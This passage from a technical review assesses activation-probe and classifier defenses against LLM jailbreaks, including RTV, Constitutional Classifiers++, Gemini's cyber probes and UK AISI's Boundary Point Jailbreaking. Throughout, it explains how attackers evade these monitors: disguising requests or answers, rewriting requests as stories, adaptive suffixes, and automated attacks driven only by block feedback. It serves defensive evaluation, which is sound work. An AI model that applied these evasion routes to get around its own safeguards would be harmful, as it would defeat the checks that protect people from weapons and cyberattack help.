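The outcomes also don't suggest that evading RTV conflicts with suppressing refusal. If it did, some prompts should have evaded RTV but still been refused, and this happened in none of the 200 attempts. Derya and Sunar reasonably take this as evidence that evasion is the harder goal, but evasion could be harder without conflicting with suppressing refusal.

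There is a more basic problem with the 7% figure. The published objective, which the search minimizes, includes the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{d_+(x)^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This term shrinks as $d_+$ grows, so it rewards the search for moving away from harmless prompts, contrary to the paper's description. It may be a misprint. However, the researchers tried five values of $\lambda$ on 20 requests, and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term were pushing the wrong way.

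Even with the sign corrected, the term would have had little influence at the chosen weight of 0.1. The earlier attack prompts had a median RTV score of 7.1, at which the term is only about 0.002, while the refusal term, a cosine, can range from −1 to 1. The search may therefore have barely optimized for evasion, and its few successes may have come mainly from running longer and checking more candidates. Until someone repeats the test with a stronger evasion term, 7% is weak evidence of robustness.

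The attacks also aimed to match only the harmless group, although RTV accepts profiles that resemble openly harmful requests as well. Prefill attacks don't change the activations for the request, so a version of RTV that uses only activations from the prompt would give them the same score as the plain harmful request, which it is designed to accept.

### Evidence from other researchers

Only RTV's designers seem to have tested it so far, and only on one model. Their adaptive tests used only suffixes. They did not try embedding attacks on either version of the defense, which they acknowledge is an important gap.

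The closest independent evidence on the supposed conflict is the attack on HiddenDetect in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. The attack fooled the detector by lowering similarity to the refusal vector, and the model still produced harmful answers in most cases. But HiddenDetect flags only high similarity, so an attacker can lower it as far as they like without being flagged, whereas RTV also flags unusually low values.

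The same study offers better support for tracking activations across layers. At every layer, its detector ranks reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. Adaptive attacks on Llama 2 7B obtained an undetected harmful answer at most 19% of the time. In one of three versions of the attack, putting more weight on evasion cut the detection rate from 80% to 29%, but the share of harmful answers also fell, from 62% to 21%. This looks more like a real trade-off between evasion and harmfulness than anything in the RTV results. However, the attacks could not optimize against the ranks directly and used a substitute, so a better substitute might weaken the trade-off.

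Other groups have run JBShield without trying to break it, so their results don't measure its resistance to adaptive attacks. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, report accuracies of 83% to 87% on PAIR prompts for three Qwen models. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, found that it flagged only 1 of 1,805 harmless prompts on Llama 3 8B, which they attribute to its permissive rule. Requiring both concepts seems to keep false alarms rare.

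An attacker could also adapt PAIR by giving the detector's score as feedback to the model that rewrites the requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tried this on a detector for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token at a time. After nine rounds of rewriting, the attack had evaded the detector and obtained a harmful answer for 11% of the requests.

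Derya and Sunar did not try this on RTV, which misses 42% of PAIR prompts even without such feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests to Llama 3 8B with no defense. If evading RTV and jailbreaking the model were independent, ordinary PAIR would do both on about 13% of requests, nearly twice the rate of the attack designed to defeat RTV.

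## Activation probes in deployed safeguards

Most attackers who beat activation monitors in research could see the model's activations or at least the monitor's scores. A customer of a commercial chatbot can see neither, and developers rarely rely on a probe alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system combines a probe with a text classifier and did very well in testing, but it is harder to tell how much of that success came from the probe.

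### Disguised text

The first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were two language models rather than probes. They were trained to recognize harmful text using examples that other models had generated from a written set of rules. One read only the user's prompt, and the other read only Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

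Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, later exploited the separation. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and others got Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt.

Disguises like these also make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

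As with most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, these losses probably come from handling disguised text, not from evading a probe. The gap between the two attacks is more worrying than the average loss because an attacker can choose the disguise that does the least damage. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find better disguises.

The researchers' first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as Claude writes. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they looked for more efficient designs.

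### A probe followed by a text classifier

In the final system, a linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system refuses if the combined score is too high. The probe adds almost no compute because Claude has to calculate the activations anyway. Its threshold can also be low, since a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second check. In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

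An attacker can get past this design either by keeping the combined score below the refusal threshold once the exchange reaches the text classifier, or by keeping the probe's score so low that the exchange never reaches it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned about the second route in 2025 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where they tested simpler probes on prompts alone. The probe's low threshold makes this route harder to use, because the attack has to score below roughly the top 5.5% of real traffic.

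### Averaging over tokens

The probe scores each token using activations from all of Claude's layers. One odd token could easily cause a false alarm, so during training the probe averages each score with the 15 before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations for token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, which suggests harmless text, whereas 16 tokens that each score 1 average 1. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number.

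Training has another difficulty, which is that each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with a harmless question, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for treating that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each token by

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

so the tokens that look most harmful to the probe count most. In a harmful exchange, this lets the probe give the opening a low score at little cost. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates the penalty on the worst false alarm, which makes sense because a single alarm can cut off the answer.

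Performance was best with a window of around 16 tokens and got worse with much shorter or longer ones. Kramár and colleagues found large errors at both extremes when they tested probes on Google's Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole input missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks buried in very long collections of code. Another probe, which used only the highest-scoring tokens, caught all the attacks in long inputs but flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. The probe they selected takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs.

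### Why the probe and the text classifier make different errors

Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe missed slightly more attacks than the Haiku-based text classifier but fewer than a text classifier a third as large. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

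The benefit of combining scores depends on this correlation. If two scores have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, it reduces it by 25%.

The lower correlation is more likely due to the probe's input than to its training data, which consisted of the same kind of exchanges, labeled by another text classifier. Each text classifier has to interpret the exchange itself, so a disguise that confuses one may well confuse the other. The probe uses activations from the model that is answering, and that model must have understood the disguised request well enough to answer it.

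The researchers did not test this explanation. A linear probe is also a much simpler classifier than a retrained language model, and that alone could make their errors differ. Training a similar probe on a separate model that reads the same text would help distinguish the two explanations.

The exchanges were also a fixed collection, and none were optimized against this combination. Bailey and colleagues found that an attack on one monitor often evades others it didn't target, so monitors whose errors look fairly independent on old attacks may fail together on new ones.

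### What the probe contributed to the results

For the red-teaming, Anthropic offered up to \$35,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on eight target questions about dangerous weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions. These are their results for four successive systems, with costs relative to the first:

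| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the system with the probe and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. It must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions, because no attack answered all eight with even half the normal detail.

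The two-stage system without a probe had passed the same test. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents that version as the production-grade defense and probes as a further exploration. But according to a footnote in the full paper, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most questions in an area. Because the bounty program missed these, its finding no universal jailbreak for the version with the probe is only moderate evidence that none exists.

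The lower rate of vulnerabilities is also weak evidence for the probe. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none would be 48%. The two systems also protected different Claude models.

The refusal rate with the probe was 0.05%, slightly above the 0.036% for the two-stage system without a probe but far below the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

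Its effect on cost is much clearer. In the two-stage system without a probe, the first text classifier accounted for about 77% of the cost. Replacing it with a nearly free probe leaves 23%. The share of traffic reaching the second stage also fell, from about 10% to 5.5%, which leaves

$$0.23 \times \frac{5.5}{10} \approx 0.13$$

or about an eighth of the original cost, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Their larger figure, a 40-fold reduction, is relative to the single exchange classifier, so it also includes earlier savings from using two stages and more efficient software. The probe therefore made the system about eight times cheaper without any visible loss of robustness, but the tests do not show that it made the system more robust.

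Cunningham and colleagues do not report the probe's score during the one serious attack. The attack may have kept that score low, or it may have reached the text classifier and passed the combined check.

### What secrecy contributes

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This might be true for attackers who can only send text, but it is not true for white-box attackers, who have repeatedly driven probes' recall to zero.

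Blandfort and Graham tested a high-stakes probe that had performed well in ordinary evaluations, with an AUC of 0.91, but GPT-5 learned to evade it from feedback alone. When GPT-5 tried to cause false alarms instead, its success rate rose from 20% to 88%.

Limiting GPT-5 to particular subjects did not prevent misses. A similar probe on a smaller model missed 40% of its high-stakes conversations about illegal activity and 89% of those about misaligned AI assistants, though each figure comes from a single run.

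A customer attacking Claude learns at most whether the system blocked an attempt, without the brief explanations that GPT-5 received, and a block may have come from the text classifier rather than the probe. This secrecy slows the search, but an attacker can still learn from repeated attempts. The customer also has to get a useful harmful answer from Claude, whereas GPT-5 could write both sides of the conversation. In a two-stage system, the probe's misses matter more than its false alarms, which the text classifier can correct.

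Kramár and colleagues found that even a single rewrite, with no feedback, could often fool a probe. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro work each request for a cyberattack into a story, then checked that the model's answer was still harmful. A more complicated version that used feedback was not significantly better. The table compares the share of attacks missed by their selected probe and by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to classify the text:

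| Attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did better on existing jailbreaks, and the language model, Flash, did better on conversations and stories, which supports combining them. Kramár and colleagues did this by sending cases to Flash only when the probe was unsure. With about 8% of cases sent, the overall error was lower than for either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Flash can't correct the probe's confident misses, because it never receives those cases. The work informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini.

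### Account bans and updates

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each attempt. The institute's paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries, at a cost of roughly \$330. On harmful biology questions that the attack had not been optimized on, the answers averaged 25.5% for technical detail, up from 0%, and 68% with better prompting. Against the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5, the average was 75.6% after about 800,000 queries.

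UK AISI describes Anthropic's system as the one that had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. This seems to mean the generation without a probe, so the attack doesn't show whether a probe would have helped, but it shows that hiding a classifier's weights and scores is not enough to stop a persistent automated attacker.

Account bans might hinder this kind of attack. The attack on Anthropic's system used more than three times as many queries as the entire red-teaming campaign against the version with the probe. If half of those queries had raised an alarm, and Anthropic banned accounts after 100 alarms, the attacker would have needed about 3,300 accounts. UK AISI attacked GPT-5 from accounts exempt from bans, and acknowledges that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary ones. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a better classifier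 for single interactions may not stop such attacks.

Bans limit how many failed attempts an attacker can learn from, whatever kind of classifier detects those attempts. Bans help much less once someone has found a universal jailbreak, because other people can use it without repeating the search. The developer then has to detect the jailbreak and update the safeguards.

Anthropic introduced a new classifier in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got its new model, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the time. In a follow-up, Anthropic lists access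 controls, safety training and later analysis of usage as further layers of defense.

Updates can also loosen a safeguard, as when Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Dual-use work such as virology stayed blocked. In its accounts of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic does not specify whether the classifiers include activation probes, so neither the bypass nor the repair is evidence about how well probes work.
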